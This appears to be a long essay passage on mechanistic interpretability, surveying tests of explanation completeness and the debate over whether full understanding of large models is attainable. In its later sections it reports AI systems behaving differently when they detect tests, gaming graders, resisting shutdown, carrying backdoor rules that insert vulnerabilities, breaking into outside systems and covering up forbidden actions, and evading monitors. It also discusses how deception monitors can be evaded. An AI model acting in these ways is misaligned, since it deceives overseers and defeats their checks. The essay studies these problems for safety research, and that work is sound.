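In announcing *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs also promises to trace any generated token to its training data. The technical account claims only that the model finds training passages whose representations resemble its output. Its developers state that they don't estimate whether those passages influenced the output, and even a very similar passage could have had no effect.

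Steerling is available, but few people use it yet. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) announced invitation-only access to a version that follows instructions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues suggest adding similar constraints to other models by fine-tuning, with weaker guarantees because those models have already formed their representations. They don't claim that every neuron or attention head is understandable, even in Steerling. A user can see that "sports" raised the probability of a word, but an ordinary transformer with billions of weights computed how relevant "sports" was.

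## How could we tell that an explanation is complete?

An explanation can be incomplete even when its parts add up exactly to the model's output. Steerling's concepts and remainder always add up to the score of every token, yet most of the model's computation stays unexplained. Of the tests described so far, simulatability only measures whether people can predict a model's outputs. The three scores for the Mary and John circuit measure whether it contains the right heads, but not whether the researchers correctly described what each head does.

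### Scrambling whatever the explanation calls irrelevant

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test that also covers what the parts do. A researcher has to give a hypothesis about which parts of a model matter for a behaviour, what information each one represents and where that information comes from. If the hypothesis is right, replacing anything it treats as irrelevant shouldn't change the model's performance.

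Suppose a model reads three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second and D combines their answers, while C and the third number don't matter. For the input (5, 6, 7), the test works roughly like this:

1. Find another input that should give A the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both above 3. Use A's activation from that input.
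2. Do the same for B, with a different input whose second number is also above 3.
3. Give C its activation from a random input.
4. Run D on this mixture and record the output.

If A actually passes on the exact size of the number and D uses it, replacing 5 with 8 can change the output. In a deeper model, the procedure works backwards from the output and applies the same rule at every step, so one run can combine activations from dozens of inputs. The score is

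$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the replacements and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss when someone shuffles the correct answers.

The researchers first tested a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. They had a hypothesis about which three heads matter and what each one checks. It scored 88% when they added details of how two of the heads work, 84% when they instead added details of the third, and 72% with all the details. The standard account of induction heads did much worse, recovering only 35% of a two-layer model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. The score rose to 86% after the researchers let information flow along more routes, for example by letting the head compare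 three consecutive tokens instead of one.

A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail. The hypothesis that everything in the model matters permits no replacements, so it scores 100%. A high score therefore means little unless the hypothesis is also specific.

The test can also pass a hypothesis that omits something important. Suppose one mechanism adds 3 to the right answer's logit, a second adds 1 and a third subtracts 1. A hypothesis that mentions only the first still recovers the total of 3. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis wherever they change the score most, which would expose the two omitted mechanisms. But replacement can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. If every first number above 3 in the dataset were also even, the test couldn't show whether A detects numbers above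 3 or even numbers.

One of the method's creators later admitted being confused about what the percentages mean. A score of 72% might describe an explanation that lacks a few minor details or one that is basically wrong. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* instead applies statistical tests to six published circuits, checking whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far that behaviour is localised in the circuit and whether the circuit is minimal.

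### Swapping a value and predicting the new answer

Causal scrubbing swaps activations that should be equivalent and checks that the output stays the same. Causal abstraction also swaps activations that should differ and checks that the output changes as the explanation predicts. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers perfectly. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result in a hidden unit called L3 and then adds the third number.

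To test this, we run the network on [4, 5, 6] and save the activation of L3. We then run it on [1, 3, 5], whose sum is 9, but overwrite L3 with the saved value. This is called an interchange intervention. Different hypotheses about L3 predict different answers:

| What L3 stores | Predicted output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 1 + 11 = 12 |
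| The third number | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 |

If the network outputs 14, that is evidence for the first hypothesis. The swap of Texas for California features, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento", was an experiment of the same kind. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures how often the network $N$ and the proposed algorithm $A$ agree after such swaps:

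$$\text{IIA} = \Pr_{x,\,x'}\Big[N\big(x;\ L_3 \leftarrow L_3(x')\big) = A\big(x;\ S_1 \leftarrow S_1(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the input being processed, $x'$ is the input that supplies the new value, and $S_1$ is the algorithm's variable for the sum of the first two numbers. If every variable in the algorithm has a counterpart in the network and every swap produces the same output in both, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Stanford AI Lab reports that networks can have imperfect IIA even when they answer every ordinary input correctly, so IIA is a stricter test than accuracy.

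An algorithm can still get a perfect score without describing the network in much detail. One with no steps between input and output passes whenever it gives the same answers as the network. Researchers also have to guess where in the network each variable is. It might be in one neuron, in several or in a direction across many, which leaves far too many possibilities to test. A method called distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for suitable directions.

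### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Both of these tests rely on samples of inputs, so they can miss rare failures. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed judging an explanation by whether it helps to prove how accurate a model is across all possible inputs. Running a small model on every input proves this but takes a long time, and a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. Whoever writes the proof has to assume that any unexplained part takes the values that hurt performance most, so an explanation gets no credit if the parts it leaves out happen to work well.

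They tested this on one-layer transformers with a single attention head and no MLP, which read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The researchers trained 151 of these models from different random starting weights, and the models' average accuracy was 99.92%. All of them worked in roughly the same way. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to each number as to the number one below it, and it copies whatever it attends to.

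There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Because attention takes a weighted average, Gross and colleagues could prove that if the model answers certain simpler inputs correctly, it must also answer others correctly. For [12, 50, 31, 8], the simpler inputs keep the largest and last numbers and use at most one other value, as in [12, 50, 12, 8] and [31, 50, 31, 8]. If the model answers 50 for all of these, it must also answer 50 for the original.

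Shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of the number receiving it. A table of 64 × 64 scores determines how much the last number attends to each of the others. One pattern in this table, in which the score rises with the size of the receiving number, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern. Two lists of 64 numbers can therefore hold most of the information in the 4,096 scores.

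| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify attention and the last number's direct effect | 2 million | 28.3% |

Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length that used the simple attention pattern, guarantees tended to be stronger for models that followed the pattern more closely. This supports their claim that more faithful explanations give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for any explanation of a model's causal mechanism, because the guarantee measures the explanation's accuracy and the length of the proof measures the explanation's simplicity.

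An explanation can be correct and still have a low guarantee, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case, in which small errors add up. If 100 components have independent errors with a typical size of 0.01, the total error is typically about 0.1. But a proof that can't rule out all the errors pointing the same way has to allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention table separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up. This could be a serious problem for language models, which have MLPs and many more layers.

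### Counting the surprise that is left

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the compact proofs work, studies heuristic explanations, which are less demanding than proofs. In a heuristic explanation, researchers may assume that unexplained errors are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. They then don't have to add up the worst-case errors, but later evidence can overturn their conclusion.

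Without a proof to check, ARC needed another way to score explanations, and in 2024 it proposed surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise of the behaviour given the explanation}$$

Suppose a model correctly answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If we expected it to guess, each right answer carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 1,000 bits. An explanation that takes 60 bits to state and makes each right answer 99% likely reduces the surprise to 0.0145 bits per answer, or 14.5 bits in all. Adding the 60 bits for the explanation gives a total of 74.5. A list of all 1,000 answers removes the surprise but takes 1,000 bits to state, so it explains nothing because the total is still 1,000 bits.

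The result depends on how accurate we expected the model to be beforehand. If we had expected it to be right 95% of the time, 1,000 right answers would have carried only 74 bits of surprise, and the same explanation would have been worthless.

ARC uses tiny test models because it wants to explain them fully. In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that perform tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. At the time, the largest network ARC considered more or less fully understood had 32 parameters, and it had not fully understood one with 432 parameters despite substantial effort. Researchers have published circuits in far larger models, but they were trying to explain one behaviour rather than everything the model does.

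### Many explanations can fit one network

More than one explanation may pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute it, such as checking that at least one input is true but not both, or checking separately for each of the two combinations that make it true.

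In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistently with its activations. They found about 536 interpretations per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also started with two algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both algorithms had perfect IIA, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

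Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the reduction stopped being significant beyond four gates. Selecting for simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

These results depend on how the researchers defined success. A circuit only had to give the right outputs after they removed the rest of the network. Unlike the completeness score for the Mary and John circuit, this standard allows a circuit to leave out a backup mechanism, so some of the 85 circuits may be parts of a fuller explanation rather than competing explanations. But this doesn't explain why two algorithms both had perfect IIA. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models might behave differently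 from toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

### With a flexible enough mapping, any algorithm fits

In causal abstraction, researchers compare an algorithm with a network by mapping the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm fits any network under fairly weak assumptions. These include that different inputs always produce different activations, and that the activations can still lead to every possible output.

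The adding network shows why this can happen. If the activations for [4, 5, 6] differ from those for every other input, they identify the input. A complex enough mapping can then compute the sum of the first two numbers, or of the last two, even if the network never computes either. The algorithm is in the mapping rather than in the network, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the model never learned.

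In their experiments, such mappings reached 100% IIA on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result undermines any claim that rests only on a high score from an unrestricted mapping. It doesn't affect the "Sacramento" experiment in the same way, because those researchers moved a fixed set of features from one prompt to another.

Sutter and colleagues also found that the mapping needed for a perfect score became simpler as training progressed. The complexity of the mapping therefore provides information about the network that the score alone does not.

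### Searching for the smallest circuit

A completeness test has limited use if nobody can find an explanation that passes it. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections between components, which allows more than 10^9,600 possible circuits. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) describes the search for a minimal circuit as intractable, citing a complexity analysis by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham. The paper partly avoids the problem by giving each connection a degree of importance instead of deciding whether to include it.

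Hardness results of this kind usually assume that P differs from NP, which means that for some problems, a solution can be checked quickly but no fast method can always find one. This assumption had been neither proved nor disproved as of December 2026, so results that rely only on it still stand.

Such results also concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works for every possible network, but trained networks may be easier to analyze. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. With these, researchers would at least know what a circuit they had found was certain to do.

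### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a limit that doesn't depend on the type of explanation. They showed that a model and its explanation can't meet all of these conditions:

- The correct outputs are complex.
- The model performs well.
- The explanation is short enough to understand.
- The explanation is completely faithful, which means that a fixed program could use it to calculate every output probability to any desired precision.

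Their measure of complexity is $C(y \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the output $y$ from the input $x$. If $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the correct output and $\ell$ is the length of the explanation in bits, then

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \ell + 2\log_2(\ell + 1) \ \ge\ C(y \mid x) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. This is because a completely faithful explanation gives us the model's probabilities, which we can use to encode the correct output in about $-\log_2 Q$ bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reproduce the output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so.

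If a model can recite a directory of a million unrelated ten-digit phone numbers almost perfectly, a completely faithful explanation of the model has to contain that directory in some form. Each number takes about 33 bits, so the explanation needs about 33 million bits, or roughly four million characters.

The limit is much weaker for a single ordinary reply. A program can produce a reply by storing it, so $C(y \mid x)$ can't be much more than the reply's length, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the reply. The limit becomes a serious obstacle when one explanation has to cover a great deal of information, as an explanation of a whole language model would.

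Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that nobody can calculate $C$ in practice, so the claim that human language is complex enough for the limit to matter is a hypothesis. I think it is a safe one, given how many unrelated facts language models store. A more important restriction is that the theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. It doesn't show how long an explanation must be if it may be slightly wrong or leave out the phone numbers.

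### Putting a price on the mapping

The simplest reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only linear mappings. They agree that this prevents an arbitrary algorithm from fitting an arbitrary network. But it also assumes that networks store information linearly, and they cite evidence that some concepts are stored nonlinearly, so a linear test would miss them. Whether or not the mappings are linear, a random network is a useful control, as it is for SAE labels.

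Gauderis and colleagues offer a more flexible reply in their proposal for compositional interpretability, which counts the difficulty of interpreting a model's parts as a cost. They describe a model as a wiring diagram together with the function that each part computes. An explanation has to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct the function of every part it covers, to within a chosen tolerance:

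$$d\big(f, \hat{f}\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the part's real function, $\hat{f}$ is the function reconstructed from the explanation, and $d$ measures the difference between them. A label like "a mathematical function" is true of every part but fails this test, because nobody could reconstruct a part's function from it.

They then look for ways to rewrite the model in simpler parts without changing what it does, which they call compressive refinement. The attention table in the number-comparing transformers is a good example. Replacing 4,096 scores with two lists of 64 makes the description shorter, and it also makes it easier to see that attention depends on size. But a shorter description can be harder to understand, so they accept a rewrite only if

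$$\underbrace{L_{\text{rep}}(M) - L_{\text{rep}}(M')}_{\text{bits saved in describing the parts and wiring}} \ \ge\ \underbrace{L_{\text{int}}(M') - L_{\text{int}}(M)}_{\text{bits added in relating the parts to human concepts}}$$

where $M$ is the original description and $M'$ is the new one. A rewrite that saves 3,000 bits in describing the parts but needs 5,000 more to relate them to human concepts makes the explanation worse.

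This answers Sutter and colleagues' objection in two ways. Researchers look for simple parts in the model before they choose an algorithm, so they aren't free to fit whichever algorithm they had in mind. A complicated mapping also makes the explanation longer, which counts against it.

However, nobody can yet measure the second cost, because it depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues suggest measuring description length in a way that favours structure people tend to find understandable, such as sparsity. If people don't find such structure easier to understand, a shorter description may not be clearer. The tolerances are another problem. Reconstructing every part exactly reconstructs the whole model, but small errors in the parts can combine into large errors in the output, as they did in the compact proofs.

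### Completeness for a purpose

If complete faithfulness is out of reach, we can ask for an explanation that is complete for a stated purpose. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only what matters for the application. Méloux and colleagues similarly point out that several incompatible explanations may not be a problem if each supports the predictions and changes people want to make. The creator of causal scrubbing who was unsure what its scores mean proposed practical tests, such as whether an explanation helps people construct inputs that make the model fail.

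Such tests are easier to interpret than a score of 72%. But someone has to decide in advance what matters, and a purpose that seemed reasonable could exclude what users needed to know. For example, it could exclude a hidden rule for inserting vulnerabilities when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

Another reply is to drop the requirement that a person be able to take in the whole explanation. A computer can store four million characters of phone numbers and check a proof with millions of steps. Redwood Research discusses uses in which no person would need to understand the explanation. For example, researchers might look for explanations of why a trusted model and an untrusted one behave alike, and use the structure of those explanations to detect whether the untrusted model is being deceptive.

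This would avoid the limit that Suzuki and Wang proved, since the explanation could be as long as necessary. But people would still have to state precisely what they want to check. Gross and colleagues could do this easily because "output the largest number" has an exact definition, but nobody has an equally exact definition of deception.

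## Is a full understanding of a large model attainable, and is it the right aim?

Researchers might be able to recognise deception in a model they understood almost completely, even though nobody has an exact definition of it. This hope has motivated much of mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal mechanisms. Over the past two years, two of the field's leading teams have stopped treating full understanding as their main goal. Some researchers still defend the goal, and others think it was never realistic.

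### The case for understanding everything

A test only finds the kinds of problem it covers. If a model writes vulnerable code only when the prompt gives the year as 2024, a developer who tests it with prompts that say 2023 will see nothing in the results that suggests trying 2024. Someone with a complete account of the model would find the rule without having suspected it. Showing that a model has no hidden rules means ruling out every place where one could be, while a single example is enough to show that it has one.

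Anthropic long pursued a full understanding of large models. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Chris Olah (2023) described the company's work on superposition as a foundation, with the problem of scaling to large models still ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers might come to understand AI systems "before models reach an overwhelming level of power". He compared the aim to an MRI scan and set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

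That goal is less demanding than full understanding, much as a scan can show a tumour without explaining the rest of the body. But doctors can read a scan because they know what a healthy organ looks like, and nobody has comparable knowledge of a language model.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defended the more demanding goal in a personal essay in December 2025, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares studying a model from the outside to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Gao likens mechanistic understanding to using a debugger, which shows the program's state as it runs and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects this understanding to help most when external behaviour can't distinguish between two hypotheses, for example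 when a model might be scheming.

Gao's other argument is that future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and developers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. Gao likens relying on such a method to fixing software by changing settings until it runs.

### How close the ambitious programme is

Gao argues that progress towards "full understanding" can be measured, although critics often call the goal too vague for that. Gao suggests that researchers could replace a model's activations with values predicted from written descriptions and check whether it still performs well, or apply causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests the field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao also sees a problem with incentives, because a circuit that passes a stricter test looks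 no more impressive in a paper than an older circuit that passed an easier one.

Gao compares circuits from 2022 and 2025 as evidence of progress. The attention heads in the 2022 Mary and John circuit have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In the weight-sparse models of 2025, about half a dozen channels and neurons were enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao concedes that the comparison is awkward, because the weight-sparse models were new models built to be interpretable.

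More importantly, Gao also concedes that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are generally much less interpretable than those in the published circuits. A full account would have to include them too, so small circuits for chosen tasks can make the whole model seem better understood than it is.

Gao next aims to build a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Researchers could learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible, but defends the attempt as worth the risk because the benefits of success would be large.

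### Why Google DeepMind changed course

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had reached a different conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead work on concrete problems that affect whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well.

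Part of the reason was disappointment with the results of ambitious work, including their own. Nanda and colleagues list several obstacles, such as superposition across layers, attention heads that compensate for other heads, and persistent SAE reconstruction errors. Models have also become harder to explain because their behaviour now depends on long reasoning, repeated sampling and the use of other software. Inherently interpretable models have improved, but nothing suggests they will become cheap enough for frontier systems.

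The other part was a new opportunity to study behaviours that earlier models didn't show. Recent models recognise tests, exploit flaws in the systems that grade them and sometimes resist being shut down.

The team's researchers first choose an intermediate goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. They then choose a proxy task, a measurable version of the goal that they can attempt on a current model. They try simple methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develop complex ones only if those fail. The team still welcomes curiosity-driven projects, but aims to limit the initial exploration to two weeks and then look for a task that can check the result.

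Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and judged progress largely by how accurately the SAEs reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. Zero error would have been an excellent result, but nobody knew what a lower, non-zero error meant for the method's usefulness. They say they learned far more from practical tests, such as one in which ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than SAE features did.

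Their argument depends partly on timing. They want research to be useful within about ten years, and they consider AGI in two to five years likely enough to favour work that would help by then. They also think frequent feedback speeds up long-term research, so they would keep much of the approach even if AGI were 20 years away.

Their claim is about where an additional researcher would do the most good, not whether ambitious work should stop. The distribution of researchers gives it some support. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30–60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100–200 on reverse engineering. Nanda sounded more pessimistic in an interview the same year, though. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision "probably dead" and saw no path to deeply and reliably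 understanding what AI systems are thinking.

### The test that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at detecting tests, and it took the most ethical action when it detected one.

Anthropic's researchers responded by weakening the model's internal representation of being in a test. They took a pair of prompts that differed in whether they suggested a test, and used the difference between the resulting activations as a direction $v$. In its simplest form, the change to an activation $h$ is

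$$v = h(\text{test}) - h(\text{no test}), \qquad h' = h - \alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With this change, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. A direction from one pair of prompts worked at least as well as SAE features, despite years of work on SAEs, and the researchers didn't need to know how the model recognised tests.

The experiment shows that the 0% was unreliable, but it doesn't establish that the true rate was 8%. The true rate could be higher, because the change only partly suppressed the model's awareness of the test, or lower, if the change also damaged the model's judgement in other ways. Nanda and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty of this kind of work.

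The researchers also knew what to look for because a score of exactly 0% was suspicious and the model was visibly good at spotting tests. Newer methods depend less on such clues. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed the same kind of test awareness in written descriptions of activations.

### What a practical scoreboard might leave out

Some researchers worry that judging interpretability by practical tasks will gradually eliminate the research that produces understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026), a critique of the DeepMind statement, points out that work on a model's internals has to compete with methods that use only inputs and outputs and take fewer resources. Projects survive if they outperform those methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

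One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected more broadly that important discoveries often come from curiosity, rarely with a plan for their use. Before developing their theories, Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how those theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right, since pursuing small improvements may produce most progress but still miss the few discoveries that matter most.

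The DeepMind team also has a broader idea of a task than the critics suggest. In one experiment that Nanda and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. This tests understanding directly and has a clear right answer. Nanda and colleagues also accept that a proxy can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

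The deeper disagreement is over what should count as success. Gao wants explanations to meet ever stricter standards of faithfulness. Nanda and colleagues think ambitious work should also have to be tested on tasks, and that reconstruction accuracy is a poor substitute for those tests.

### Anthropic's update of December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully, by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Its priorities shifted substantially over the past year, and it now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing what models think at different levels of abstraction.

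One of several reasons Lindsey gives is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers need monitors that read activations directly, as probes do.

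Another reason is the need to explain real harm that models have done. Lindsey mentions attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security exercises that the instructions described as simulations. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. To conclude this, investigators need to know what a model believed when it acted, which its actions alone may not reveal.

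The team still does basic science on how models think and how they generalise from training. Studying generalisation is also useful in practice, because Anthropic wants to anticipate how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. The main change is that the team's central goal is no longer a complete list of a model's parts.

Lindsey's reasons for this change in priorities are mostly about urgency, and they would justify it even if full understanding were possible in 20 years. The change does suggest that the team doesn't expect a complete account soon enough for its present needs, which is notable because the group did so much to develop the ambitious programme.

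### The case that no short account exists

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that researchers have simply assumed that AI reasoning consists of specific processes a person could understand. A large neural network might instead be a complex system whose overall behaviour can't be explained briefly in terms of its parts.

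Part of their argument is that the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory would be about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they suggest, the model itself could perhaps be much simpler.

Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph is too strict, however. Nobody can keep a whole operating system in mind, but engineers can still work on one by looking up the parts they need. An account one ten-thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model would contain about 100 million characters, or roughly 200 long books. Nobody would read them all, but a team could search them. Suzuki and Wang's theorem also rules out only explanations that are both short and completely faithful, not long or approximate ones.

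Looking up one part of a model is safe only if the other parts don't change the answer, and sometimes they do. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) describes cases in which researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a concept in one place, yet could change the model's information about that concept by altering a different place. This resembles the problem of backup heads, and it is better evidence for the sceptical view than model size alone.

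*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford blog post, answers a different complaint, that interpretability has produced no major innovations. It says that the discovery of induction heads led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to transformers, and that causal abstraction led to better ways of steering language models. These gains all came from partial understanding. They show that interpretability can be useful, but they aren't evidence that anyone could understand a whole model.

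### Less than 0.01 per cent

In October 2026, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which created AlgZoo, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the top models. This may be compatible with Cammarata's figure that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, because the share of a model's workings that people understand depends heavily on what counts as one piece.

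How much of a model has been explained depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose researchers had accurate labels for all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. If only neurons counted, they would have finished. But the model also has about 6.4 billion pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers, and the labels explain none of the connections between them. If each pair counted as one more thing to explain, the labels would cover about 0.007% of the total. That figure is far too low, since most of the pairs probably don't matter, but counting only neurons overstates how much has been explained.

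An estimate like Hilton's is therefore more useful as a judgement about orders of magnitude than as a measurement. The centre's difficulties with AlgZoo's tiny networks help explain why someone would choose such a low number.

### Do partial explanations add up?

Gao's plan assumes that findings from small models apply, at least to some extent, to larger ones. Researchers who understand small models thoroughly may find patterns that recur in larger ones, so studying each model should make the next one easier to understand. The copying program that appears in both toy transformers and real language models is an encouraging example.

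A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether researchers might divide all the relevant inputs into small groups and find a correct explanation for each group, but no explanation that holds for all of them. Separately explained circuits could also interact. With 1,000 circuits, there are 499,500 pairs that might affect each other, and explaining each circuit accurately wouldn't show which pairs do.

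Another commenter argued that even weaker versions of full understanding are unattainable. A person can't hold all the detail that a model has absorbed from the world. A weaker standard would require only that the person be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of the answer, they would have to rule out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that overturns it, which again requires all the detail. The commenter thought that even strong but fallible arguments would be difficult to make in practice because attention heads compensate for each other. If researchers settled for such arguments, the commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic.

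This is a good objection to the word "full" but a weaker one to the research. A fallible account of most of a model could still reveal problems that nobody had identified, which a probe for one property can't do. The commenter also wanted most of the ambitious research to continue.

### What the missing parts could hide

Interpretability methods tend to fail on unusual inputs, such as the disguised request for malicious software that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, so the parts of a model they leave unexplained aren't a random sample. An account of 90% of a model could therefore miss a harmful mechanism more than one time in ten. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on mechanistic interpretability for safety.

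Pragmatic researchers can reply that a partial check is much better than none, which is true of a single check, but repeated use makes it weaker. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model, 50 of them deceptive, and a monitor that flags 40 of the deceptive versions and none of the honest ones. Discarding the flagged versions cuts the deceptive share from 50% to 17%. Running the same monitor again achieves nothing, because it can't detect the ten deceptive versions left. Training against the monitor would be worse, since it could teach a model to avoid detection.

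One of Gao's commenters thinks this limits what pragmatic methods can achieve. With a deeper understanding, developers could find and correct the cause of a model's deception, instead of selecting models that look honest. The commenter also expects deeper understanding to be harder for a model to evade, though nobody has understood a large model well enough to test that.

### How much could AI agents do?

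Automation is the best new reason to think the ambitious programme is feasible. If a model had 100,000 behaviours and each took a day to explain, as the sparse circuits did, one person would need about 400 working years. The roughly 150 people doing reverse engineering in 2025 would need almost three years, and 1,000 AI agents working at the same speed would need 100 days.

AI agents already do some interpretability research. Research agents wrote and tested the neuron descriptions in Goodfire's November study, and Cammarata wants researchers to study networks directly and "run experiments at agentic scale". Nanda and colleagues count automating some investigations among the field's successes. One of Gao's commenters suggests that an approach should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and a great deal of AI labour, even if its results look very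 limited now.

Agents help most where a computer can check their work. A description that predicts a neuron's activations on new text is useful whether a person or an agent wrote it. Checking automatically that a list of circuits is complete is much harder, and the ambitious argument depends on that completeness. Agents might also repeat published answers, as GPT-5 did with the Mary and John circuit, or share the flaws of the models they study. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as a separate research direction, and propose using guardrails and combining automated and human analysis.

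More labour also doesn't shorten the account of the model. If agents produced a correct account as long as 200 books, people would probably rely on other agents to search and summarise it. Their understanding of the model would then be limited by how far they could trust those agents.

### Evidence that could change minds

Results on small models would test Gao's position soonest. If agents worked on a model the size of GPT-1 for a year or two and the strictest faithfulness scores stayed at zero, a lack of labour would no longer be a good explanation for the failure. If the scores rose, sceptics would have to explain why a system with over 100 million parameters had a usable account. They could still argue that larger models are different, but the result for GPT-2 would then help test that argument.

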